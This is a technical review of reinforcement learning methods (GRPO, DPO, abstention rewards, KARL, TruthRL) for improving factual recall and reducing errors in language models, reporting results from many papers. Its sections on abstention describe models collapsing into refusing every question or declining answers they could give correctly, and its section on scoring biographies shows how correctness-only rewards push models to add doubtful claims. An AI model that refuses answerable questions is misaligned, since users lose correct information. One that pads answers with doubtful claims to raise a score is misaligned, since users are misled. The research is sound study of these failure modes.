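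Other models depend more on having both right and wrong attempts. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved when trained on either kind alone, though less than on both, whereas a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse on either alone. Qwen3-8B-Base began to guess answers without working them out when trained only on right attempts. Trained only on wrong attempts, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters, because the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, giving right attempts half the weight of wrong ones produced the best validation results.

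Wrong attempts help in most of these experiments, but *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can add little when compared with a good method that trains only on right answers. The paper compares GRPO with rejection sampling fine-tuning, repeated with fresh samples in each round. It also gives rejection sampling two features that GRPO already has: a correction for slightly out-of-date samples and a limit on the size of each update. The figures are average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, in per cent.

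| Method | Uses wrong attempts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Rejection sampling | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Rejection sampling with both devices | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

When the training techniques are matched, the Qwen model's scores with and without wrong attempts differ by 0.2 points. The first comparison, which did not match them, showed a 4-point advantage for including wrong attempts. Training only on right answers was faster at first but fell behind after about 100 rounds, when the model's answers had lost their variety.

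Training with plain rewards did worse than the improved rejection sampling, even though it used more of the data. Xiong and colleagues attributed much of this weaker performance to problems on which every attempt was wrong. Without a baseline, training on these problems makes all the model's attempts less likely without favouring any particular alternative. GRPO ignores these problems, and dropping them from the plain version produced the largest improvement of any single change.

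### From derivations to recalled facts

All of this concerns reasoning, and wrong answers should be less useful for teaching facts such as birthdays. The same algebra mistake can occur in many problems, so penalising it in one may help with the others, whereas wrongly giving a chemist's birthday as "3 July" is an error about that chemist alone. A model that abandons a bad line of argument may also find another that leads to the answer, but it cannot reason its way to a birthday it never learned. Obscure facts resemble the logic puzzles more than the maths problems, and they produce the kind of groups that caused the harm in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, in which every answer is wrong.

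However, a model may store a fact and still usually give a different answer, in which case suppressing its most common error could help. Factual mistakes may also be useful for training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) found that models learned more from wrong solutions with coherent reasoning than from obviously flawed ones, and that the mistakes in the coherent solutions were mostly wrong facts, theorems or definitions.

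Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on recall in *Beyond Reasoning*. They asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for short factual answers with no reasoning, and removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set. They trained with GRPO, using the 1 / 0 / 0 reward from the first section, which also makes wrong answers less likely. They compared it with fine-tuning on reference answers, repeated rejection sampling, and DPO on fixed pairs of the reference answer and the model's most common error. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

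| Method | Uses wrong answers | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24.8 | 55.9 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | no | 26.2 | 57.3 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| Rejection sampling | no | 29.7 | 59.5 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| DPO | yes | 25.5 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| GRPO | yes | 39.1 | 65.2 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GRPO gained three times as much as rejection sampling. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on right answers alone isn't enough to improve recall reliably. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answers, because the two methods differed in other ways. The rejection sampling ran in different software, took one right answer per question in each round, and kept training on questions the model always got right, which GRPO skips. It also lacked the two techniques that closed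 almost the whole gap in the maths experiments. DPO used wrong answers and gained almost nothing, so including them in the data isn't enough. The negative signal may account for part of the 9-point difference, but showing that would require running GRPO with the wrong answers masked out.

The study is more informative about where the new right answers come from. Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question and counted how many were right. Of the questions that the model's most likely answer got wrong, training fixed about 84% of those with at least 65 right samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and 6% to 13% of those with none. One or two attempts after training were about as likely to include a right answer as 16 or 32 before it, and by 256 attempts most of the advantage had gone. So training mostly moved probability to right answers that the model could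 already produce, as expected from the arithmetic.

The training did more than make the model give its most common answer more consistently, since taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model brought only marginal gains. None of these facts was in the training set, so no update had penalised the particular errors that disappeared. Something general carried over from one question to another, but the experiments don't establish what.

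No method helped on SimpleQA, where the model answered only about 4% of questions correctly at the start. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of correct samples to reward, which would also be the problem with most questions about obscure people's birthdays.

*EAPO* (2026) tested longer, open-ended answers by training Qwen3-8B on only right or only wrong samples. A language model judge scored the right-only version 0.783 and the wrong-only version 0.544, but the wrong-only version did better on word overlap with the reference answers and on a relevance score. GRPO, which used both kinds of sample, had more balanced results. The judge rated general quality, so these scores don't show which version made more factual errors.

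### Pushing down the popular answer

When a model has stored a fact but favours a more common falsehood, a developer can target the falsehood directly. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue that this kind of imbalance is a main cause of factual errors. In their example, statements that brand A's shoes are red appear a thousand times more often in the training text than statements that brand B's are blue, so the model learns to follow "shoes are" with "red", whatever the brand. When they asked a model what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among its top 50 candidates, with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-33}$.

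Liu and colleagues' method works on base models, before any instruction training. For each category of question, it collects the 20 answers the model gives most often, then pairs each true answer with five of them, drawn at random. This avoids penalising errors that the model rarely makes. The training loss combines DPO on these pairs with ordinary next-token training on the true statements. Liu and colleagues call the principle "debiasing then learning", though the combined loss does both at once.

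They also tried each part alone. The table shows percentage accuracy for two sizes of Qwen3 on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, and on a set of Wikidata facts.

| Training | PopQA, 4B | PopQA, 8B | Wikidata, 4B | Wikidata, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| True-false pairs only | 9.7 | 13.1 | 33.8 | 38.5 |
| True statements only | 30.0 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 31.5 |
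| Both | 37.7 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 47.6 |

The combination beat true statements alone by 8 to 16 points. This is the best evidence that training a model against falsehoods can help it learn facts. However, each pair also contains the true answer, so the combined method trains the model towards that answer twice, which may explain some of the gain. The training set also held about 13,000 of the roughly 14,000 PopQA questions, so the test must consist largely of facts the model had just been trained on. It measures how well the method teaches a given set of facts, whereas Yang and colleagues measured recall of facts outside the training set.

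The results for Llama3-8B are also strange. Training on true statements alone lowered its PopQA accuracy from 24% to 13%, while training on the combination raised it to 50%. When training on the answers makes a model worse at the same questions, something in the training has probably gone wrong, and the baseline is then too weak to be much use for judging the value of the pairs.

The second row of the table shows that training on pairs alone made both models less accurate on PopQA than no training. The share of questions for which the 4B model's 50 best candidates included the right answer fell from 32% to 18%, even though the preferred answer in every training pair was correct.

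### When the preferred answer becomes less likely too

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this kind of failure likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the preferred output falls even as the training loss steadily decreases. This is sometimes harmless because the probability moves to other good outputs. The paper calls it catastrophic when the probability moves to something much worse, such as an answer with the opposite meaning. It shows that this can happen even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers.

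DPO permits this because its loss measures only the gap between the two outputs. Suppose training cuts the correct date, "12 March", from 10% to 5% and the wrong one, "3 July", from 30% to 3%. With $\beta = 1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.18, even though the correct date is now half as likely as before. The 32 percentage points that the two dates lost have gone to answers outside the pair.

Displacement, which the loss doesn't prevent, happens because the scores for all answers come from shared parameters. If every answer had its own separate score, one DPO step would raise the preferred score, lower the rejected one by the same amount and leave the rest alone, so the preferred answer would always gain. In a real network, the update shifts the model's internal state in the direction that separates the two answers, and any third answer that lies further along that direction gains more than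 the preferred one. When the model represents the two answers very similarly, as it may well do with two dates, the shift hardly favours either of them and mostly raises the score of some other answer.

Liu and colleagues point to a further difficulty with obscure facts. When the true answer starts out extremely unlikely, DPO tends to widen the gap in log-probability between the true and false answers by making the false one less likely, not by making the true one more likely. This can continue indefinitely because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit.

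Their remedy is the next-token term, which rewards the model for raising the true answer's probability, not just its lead over the false one. It turned the losses on PopQA into large gains. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, alter the DPO objective so that a developer can control how far the preferred output's probability moves. They prove that raising this probability narrows the preferred output's margin over the rejected one. The narrower margin makes sense for a developer who mainly wants the model to say "12 March", but perhaps not for one who mainly wants it to stop saying "3 July".

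GRPO and rejection sampling don't have this problem in the same form, because they reward a right answer without pairing it with a specific competing answer. But every method updates shared parameters, so a penalty on one date can still make the model less likely to produce a similar date.

### Errors inside right answers

Rewarding right answers can also reinforce errors when the model reasons before it answers. A model might write that the chemist was born on 3 July, correct itself, and finish with 12 March. The verifier checks only the final answer, so the update makes the whole passage more likely, including the wrong date.

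Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether rewarding a correct final answer also reinforces false claims in the reasoning before it. They studied six open models trained with GRPO on trivia and on questions about a set of stories. Between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim. They took false claims from attempts with a correct final answer, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and checked how often the model picked the false claim before and after the update that rewarded the attempt. The rate rose by 4.8 points on average, compared with 0.2 points for false claims from questions the models never trained on.

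On the trivia questions, the models memorised false claims they had retracted almost exactly as strongly as those they had not. This memorisation was strongest on the hardest questions, probably because GRPO gives a rare right answer a larger advantage. A weak KL penalty reduced it by only half a point.

The models also became worse at rejecting the false claims. After the reward, they picked "none of the above" 7 points less often when it was the correct choice. Choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer unprompted, so these figures don't translate directly into an error rate. But the probability of generating the false claims also rose sharply after the update and stayed up.

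This complicates the idea that right samples teach truths and wrong samples teach what to avoid. Judging each statement separately would help, but it would require much more checking and a decision about whether to penalise the retracted claims. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalising every false statement might suppress the habit of proposing an idea and then rejecting it, which is part of what makes reasoning effective.

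## Short answers: whether penalties add correct answers or only remove wrong ones

A model trained to avoid errors can replace its wrong answers with right ones or with "I don't know". Both changes improve its score under a penalty, but only the first gives users more correct information. The two are easy to distinguish on short questions, because every reply is right, wrong or an abstention, and researchers can count each type before and after training.

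### One change to the reward

The closest comparison comes from Wei and colleagues, whose TruthRL method uses GRPO with a three-outcome reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions with accompanying web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three datasets not used in training: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. They ran everything twice, once with retrieved documents in the prompt and once without them (closed-book). The prompt always allowed "I don't know", and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judged each answer against a reference.

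The two-outcome version gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-outcome version changes only the reward for abstaining, from −1 to 0. Both deduct a point for an error, so comparing them tests the effect of ranking an error below an abstention, not the effect of the deduction itself.

The table shows Llama's results in per cent, averaged over the four test sets. It includes rejection sampling fine-tuning and R-Tuning, both of which use "I don't know" as the label for questions the model never got right. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human preferences, and RLKF is an earlier method for teaching models to decline questions beyond their knowledge.

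| Training | Closed-book: right | Wrong | Abstained | With retrieval: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 | 37.7 | 53.5 | 8.8 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 7.5 |
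| RLKF | 24.9 | 34.7 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 27.6 |
| Two-outcome reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-outcome reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

In closed-book tests, moving from two outcomes to three avoided 42.8 errors per 100 questions and lost 5.7 right answers, a ratio of 0.13 right answers lost per error avoided. With retrieval, the change avoided 28.9 errors and lost 7.8 right answers, a ratio of 0.27. Qwen's ratios were similar, at 0.17 closed-book and 0.29 with retrieval.

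The number of correct answers lost per error removed is also the penalty at which the two models would tie. If the harm of an error to a user is more than 0.13 points, the three-outcome Llama is the better closed-book model, and below that the two-outcome one is. Retrieval raises this ratio because the documents let the model answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer hopeless guesses to give up. About 12% of the answers Llama gave up closed-book would have been right, compared with 21% with retrieval.

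Wei and colleagues also found that, as the birthday example predicts, abstentions became more common during training in groups of sampled outputs without a right answer and less common in groups with one. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the three-outcome model abstained on 84.5%, while the two-outcome model got nearly all of them wrong.

### Moving the threshold

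Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which shows how many correct answers are lost as a model becomes more cautious. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for an error and $r$ for abstaining, answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore set thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The two-outcome reward is the case $r=-1$, where the threshold is zero. The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieval.

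| Abstention reward | Threshold | Equivalent λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (two outcomes) | 0% | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

If the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, an ideal model gives up only answers whose chance of being right lies between those figures. It should lose between 1 and 3 right answers for each error avoided. More generally, this ratio should lie between the old and new values of $\lambda$.

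Llama's last step removed 6.1 correct answers and 3.6 errors, or 1.7 correct answers per error, well inside the expected range. The first step removed 0.21 correct answers per error, also inside its expected range of 0 to 1/3. The middle step removed only 0.15, below its expected minimum of 1/3, so the model trained with −0.5 was probably still giving many answers that it should have declined to give. With only one model per setting, some of this could be chance.

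The paper concludes that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but it measures balance as the share of right answers minus the share of errors. This is the scoring rule for $\lambda = 1$, so the reward that matches that rule should score highest. If each error instead subtracts three points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores +3.1 and the one trained with 0 scores −1.6.

### Fine-tuning on abstentions

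In the closed-book test, R-Tuning made Llama abstain about as often as the three-outcome reward did, but it was much worse at choosing when to abstain. It produced 11 fewer right answers and 13 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Both models were trained only on CRAG, but the R-Tuning model also declined 91% of school maths problems and got 2.4% right. The untrained model got 83% right, and the three-outcome model got 85%.

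Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which never trains on wrong answers, barely changed Llama. But for Qwen with retrieval, it raised correct answers from 38.6% to 41.1% and cut errors from 46.5% to 30.2%. The three-outcome reward cut Qwen's errors more, to 14.6%, but left it with 37.6% correct. Positive-only training can therefore increase correct answers and reduce errors, at least when the retrieved documents may contain the answer.

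These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty. The fine-tuning methods use a lenient rule for what counts as known, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.004, compared with 1 for the three-outcome reward. A stricter rule might have removed many more errors. The fine-tuned models also learned from labels fixed before training, while GRPO kept generating new answers during training.

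A test with DPO suggests that it helps to train on new answers from the current model. Wei and colleagues trained Llama to prefer "I don't know" to an error on questions it couldn't answer, and a right answer to an error on the rest. With retrieval, training on one fixed set of pairs left it with 51% errors. Three further rounds, each with new pairs from the current model, cut errors to 32%, with 44% right, but a fourth raised errors to 43%. All these versions were trained to prefer abstentions to errors on unknown questions, so that preference alone doesn't explain GRPO's 19% error rate.

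### A higher price for the same reward

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on the same two models and found a much larger downside. They trained on 19,200 closed-book questions from Natural Questions and asked for short answers without reasoning. Their two-outcome reward was 1 / 0 / 0, which GRPO treats the same as +1 / −1 / −1. The table gives percentages for Llama. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions.

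| Test set | Two outcomes: right | Wrong | Three outcomes: right | Wrong | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.3 | 43.7 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 0.66 |
| TriviaQA | 76.8 | 23.2 | 61.4 | 6.3 | 0.91 |
| BioASQ | 66.0 | 34.0 | 39.0 | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.4 | 17.6 | 71.9 | 10.0 | 1.38 |

On Natural Questions, the model trained by Wei and colleagues lost only 0.17 right answers for each error removed, though it started from the same model and used the same reward. It trained on different questions and reasoned before answering, and neither paper establishes which difference matters. The model tested on ARC-Challenge lost 1.38 right answers for each error removed. An ideal model with a 50% threshold would lose at most 1, so this model must have declined many science questions that it would probably have got right.

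Gao and colleagues blame what they call an abstention trap. Before training, they sampled groups of eight answers to each question and looked at those that could teach the model whether to abstain. Most of these groups contained only errors and abstentions, in which case the update always favours abstaining. The model therefore learns to abstain before it becomes more accurate. With 64 questions per update, it soon abstained on everything. With 128 or 256, it still lost accuracy early on, but less severely. Batch size can't be the whole explanation, since Wei and colleagues also used 64 questions per update and saw no collapse.

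The proposed remedy, KARL, gives abstaining +1 if every attempt in the group is wrong and −1 if any attempt is right. Right answers always earn +1 and wrong answers −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use the two-outcome reward instead, so that the model practises answering. On Natural Questions, KARL got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, while the three-outcome model got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong.

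The KARL reward also has a lower threshold for answering. Suppose the other seven samples in a group of eight are all attempts, each with a chance $q$ of being right. Abstaining earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability $(1-q)^7$, while answering earns +1 with probability $q$. Answering is therefore better when $q$ exceeds about 20%. With groups of four, the threshold rises to 32%, and the model abstained on 57% of questions instead of 41%. Groups of 16 should lower the threshold to 13%, but they made almost no difference.

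A lower threshold can't account for the whole improvement. Moving from 50% to 20% should bring at most one extra right answer per extra error, but KARL gained between 1.5 and 9 per extra error on the four test sets. Either the fixed reward had made the model withhold answers it was fairly sure of, or first-stage practice had enabled it to answer more questions correctly.

The practice stage can't use the two-outcome reward alone. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because there were no abstentions left to reward. Training KARL on questions that the model already got right 90% of the time had almost the same result, with 0.5% abstentions and 51% errors.

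### From no abstention to nothing else

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show that a small model can respond sharply to the reward. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on medical entrance exam questions that had four options plus "I don't know" as a fifth. Right answers earned +1 and errors −1, and only the reward for abstaining varied. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, errors and abstentions.

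| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so models have no reason to abstain at the lowest threshold, and neither did. The other rows fit the theory that refusal collapse becomes a risk when a model's average chance of being right falls below the threshold. Granite initially got 47% of questions right when it had to answer, and it went from abstaining rarely to abstaining often between thresholds of 37.5% and 50%. Qwen started at 67.5%, just above the highest threshold in the table, and never collapsed. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but a change from 0% to 100% is far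 too large to be noise.

The same kind of reward had no effect on abstention in open-ended maths problems. Before training, Granite wrote "I don't know" in 0.03% of its answers, even though the prompt allowed it. At that rate, a group of eight samples would contain an abstention about once in 400 problems, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model's share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%, but the other 34% were all wrong and it never abstained.

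Jha and colleagues introduced abstentions by first fine-tuning the model with "I don't know" as the label for 30% of the problems, chosen at random. After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% of problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They describe this as halving the errors for a loss of about 10 points in accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the method avoided 8 errors per 100 problems but lost 31 right answers, or almost 4 for each error avoided. As with the random labels described earlier, the model had no way to learn which problems it should decline.

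### Penalising needless refusals

If a model abstains too often, developers can penalise abstentions instead of errors. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this in *Abstain-R1*, training a 3-billion-parameter model on both answerable questions and questions that lacked necessary information, such as the definition of a variable. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and "I don't know" lost a point, so an error scored better than an abstention. On unanswerable questions, where an abstention scored better than an error, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7.

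The table shows the effects of different deductions for needless refusals. All figures are percentages, and the errors are calculated from the other two columns for answerable questions.

| Training | Answerable: right | Wrong | Refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| No deduction | 46.1 | 17.7 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| 0.5 points | 57.1 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
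| 1 point | 57.2 | 22.4 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 32.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

A deduction of 1 point recovered 11 right answers per 100 answerable questions but added about 5 errors. It also made the model refuse fewer unanswerable questions. The last row shows how many right answers the model could give when nothing in training encouraged it to refuse. The model then gave about 10 more right answers and 10 more errors, and it answered nearly every unanswerable question.

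This reward requires the developer to know which questions are answerable. No model can answer a question with a missing variable, but a question about a chemist's birthday has an answer that some models may be able to recall and others may not. To penalise only needless refusals of birthday questions, the developer would first have to estimate which birthdays the model can recall.

*To Answer or to Abstain* makes that estimate for search agents, which look up evidence in several steps before they answer. Its method, AWA-RL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an error and $1-p^{\gamma}$ for abstaining. Here $p$ is an earlier version's success rate on the question, and $\gamma$ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.2$, abstaining on a question with a 30% success rate earns 0.21 points. Without the method's adjustments during training, the agent should therefore answer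 that question if its chance of being right is above 21%.

A fixed reward for abstaining failed when Qwen2.5-7B trained without any prior examples of searching. With 0.05 points for abstaining, the agent abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right, although the reward should have discouraged only guesses with less than a 5% chance of being right. With no reward for abstaining, it got 49% right. Group normalisation is probably the cause, because in a group that contains only errors and abstentions, 0.05 points has the same effect as a full point. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search will produce many such groups.

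Agents that first trained on 5,000 search examples from a stronger model didn't collapse. The table compares those agents' results under fixed and adaptive rewards, averaged over three question sets.

| Abstention reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Adaptive, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
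| Adaptive, $\gamma = 1$ | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

None of the agents trained to abstain got more questions right than the agent with no reward for abstaining. At an error rate of about 28%, the adaptive reward kept 4 more right answers per 100 questions than the fixed one, and it reduced the number of right answers lost per error avoided from 0.39 to 0.15. Its advantage was smaller among the more cautious agents, where it kept 2 more right answers per 100 questions but also allowed nearly 2 more errors.

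### Larger penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested a much wider range of penalties. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty kept its effect. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20.

With no penalty, the model got about 84% of the puzzles right and 16% wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, it got 77.5% right and less than 2% wrong, losing about 0.4 correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided. It abstained on roughly 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With $\lambda = 20$, which implies a confidence threshold of 95%, it abstained on everything.

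The model trained with $\lambda = 10$ almost collapsed as well. About 80 steps into training, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%. It abstained on more than 95% of the harder puzzles throughout. Its recovery on the easier puzzles was much quicker than in Che and colleagues' trivia experiments, where the one model that recovered took thousands of updates.

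On hard maths problems, the trade-off clearly worsened for a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. The shares of right answers in the first and last rows can be calculated from the other figures.

| λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The first increase in the penalty avoided about 5 errors and lost 1 right answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 avoided 3.5 more errors and lost nearly 25 right answers, or about 7 right answers lost for each error avoided. An ideal model would lose between 1 and 10 for each error avoided, so the harsh penalty worked as intended. It suits a user for whom one error outweighs seven right answers.

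An abstention can also prompt another attempt. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the $\lambda = 1$ model the same puzzle again each time it abstained, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, compared with 84% for the unpenalised model on a single try. The extra right answers came from extra computation on the puzzles where the model had abstained. The gain was smaller on maths.

### Whether any of the right answers are new

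In closed-book tests, the three-outcome reward reduced the number of right answers. Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues each tested two models on four question sets, and in all 16 cases the trained model got fewer questions right than it had before training, by between 0.1 and 18 points. With the two-outcome reward, the number of right answers usually rose. Llama, for example, went from 39% right to 56% on Natural Questions. So reinforcement learning can help a model recall more right answers, but the gain doesn't show in the count when the reward makes abstaining attractive.

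KARL is a partial exception. It raised Llama's right answers on Natural Questions by 4 points over the untrained model and cut errors by 39 points. But its first stage includes training with the two-outcome reward, which on its own raised right answers by nearly 18 points.

A model that gives fewer correct answers may know just as much but withhold some of them. Requiring it to answer every question tests this. He and colleagues ran this test on RLEC, their method that states the threshold in the prompt. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of RLEC and ordinary training for correctness when neither model may abstain.

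| Model and training | SimpleQA-Verified | AA-Omniscience | HotpotQA, with paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, correctness only | 5.2 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| 4B, RLEC | 4.8 | 14.2 | 67.6 |
| 30B, correctness only | 9.4 | 18.2 | 68.9 |
| 30B, RLEC | 8.3 | 20.0 | 66.6 |

On the two closed-book sets, the differences are small and go in both directions. Penalties neither taught the models obscure facts nor made them forget any. This is the best evidence that, for short factual questions, a penalty mainly changes which answers the model gives. However, in a tenth of RLEC's training prompts, the threshold was zero and the reward had only two outcomes, so the model still got some practice at answering every question. A model trained only with a fixed penalty might do worse.

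With retrieval, training can increase the number of correct answers because the model can learn to read documents better. Wei and colleagues tested their three-outcome reward on five models using CRAG's web pages.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0% | 48.9% | 45.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1% | 38.1% | 45.4% | 16.2% |
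| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0% | 50.4% | 38.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8% | 56.6% | 43.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.2% | 58.2% | 27.1% | 18.2% |

Four of the five models gave more right answers after training, but only Llama-3.1-8B gained more than 2 points. It also improved on all four test sets, by an average of 6.7 points. The two-outcome reward raised the same average by 14.5 points, so ranking errors below abstentions can't be the source of the gain. The three-outcome model may have learned to read just as well but abstain on questions it could answer correctly, which would explain the difference of about 8 points. Or it may have learned less because it attempted fewer questions in training. Forcing it to answer would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't include that test.

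## Long answers: whether counting errors improves on counting correct claims

If a model is asked for a chemist's birthday and is unsure of it, it must either give a date or abstain. If it is asked for a biography, it can also leave out the birthday and write the rest. Penalising errors could therefore do little harm to long answers, since the model can drop doubtful claims one at a time. But it can also lower its error rate by writing less about everything, and the scoring formula strongly affects which of the two it learns.

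### Scoring a biography

Evaluators usually measure factual precision by having a language model split the response into claims and check each one against evidence. "Born in Leeds on 3 July, she studied in Manchester" contains three claims, one each about her birthplace, birthday and university. FActScore, an early version of this method, looks for evidence in Wikipedia, while the newer VeriScore searches Google and extracts only verifiable claims.

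The designer also has to decide how to treat claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, checked about 107,000 claims that Qwen2.5-14B made in answer to questions based on Wikipedia articles. The evidence supported 60% of the claims, contradicted 9% and did neither for nearly a third. The error rate is therefore 40% if every unsupported claim counts as an error, and 9% if only contradicted claims count.

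### Three biographies and five rewards

Suppose the model writes three biographies of the chemist. The evidence supports 8 of the 10 claims in the first, all 4 in the second and 14 of the 20 in the third. In the table, $S$ is the number of supported claims, $U$ the number of unsupported ones and $T$ the total. Adding another claim raises the expected reward only if the probability that the claim is supported exceeds the value in the last column.

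| Reward | 8 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 14 of 20 | Add a claim if its chance of support is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0% |
| $S - U$ | 6 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| $S - 2U$ | 4 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| $S/(T+1)$, smoothed precision | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.67 | the response's current score |
| 1 if there are no errors, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | never |

Counting only supported claims gives the third biography the highest score, although it has the most errors. False claims don't lower the score, so the model can raise its expected score by adding claims, however doubtful. If GRPO sampled these three biographies as a group, the third would get an advantage of +1.30 and the error-free second one −1.14. The update would make six false claims more likely and four true ones less likely.

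Deducting one point for each unsupported claim leaves the order unchanged here, but the model no longer gains by adding claims more likely to be false than true. The probability of being correct above which adding a claim raises the expected score is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, as for short answers. A two-point deduction raises this threshold to 67% and puts the third biography last.

A designer can get the same result without counting errors. Since $U = T - S$, the reward $S - U$ equals $2S - T$, or two points for each correct claim minus one point for every claim. Rewarding correct claims and penalising length, measured in claims, therefore also penalises errors, just as giving credit for abstaining does in short answers.

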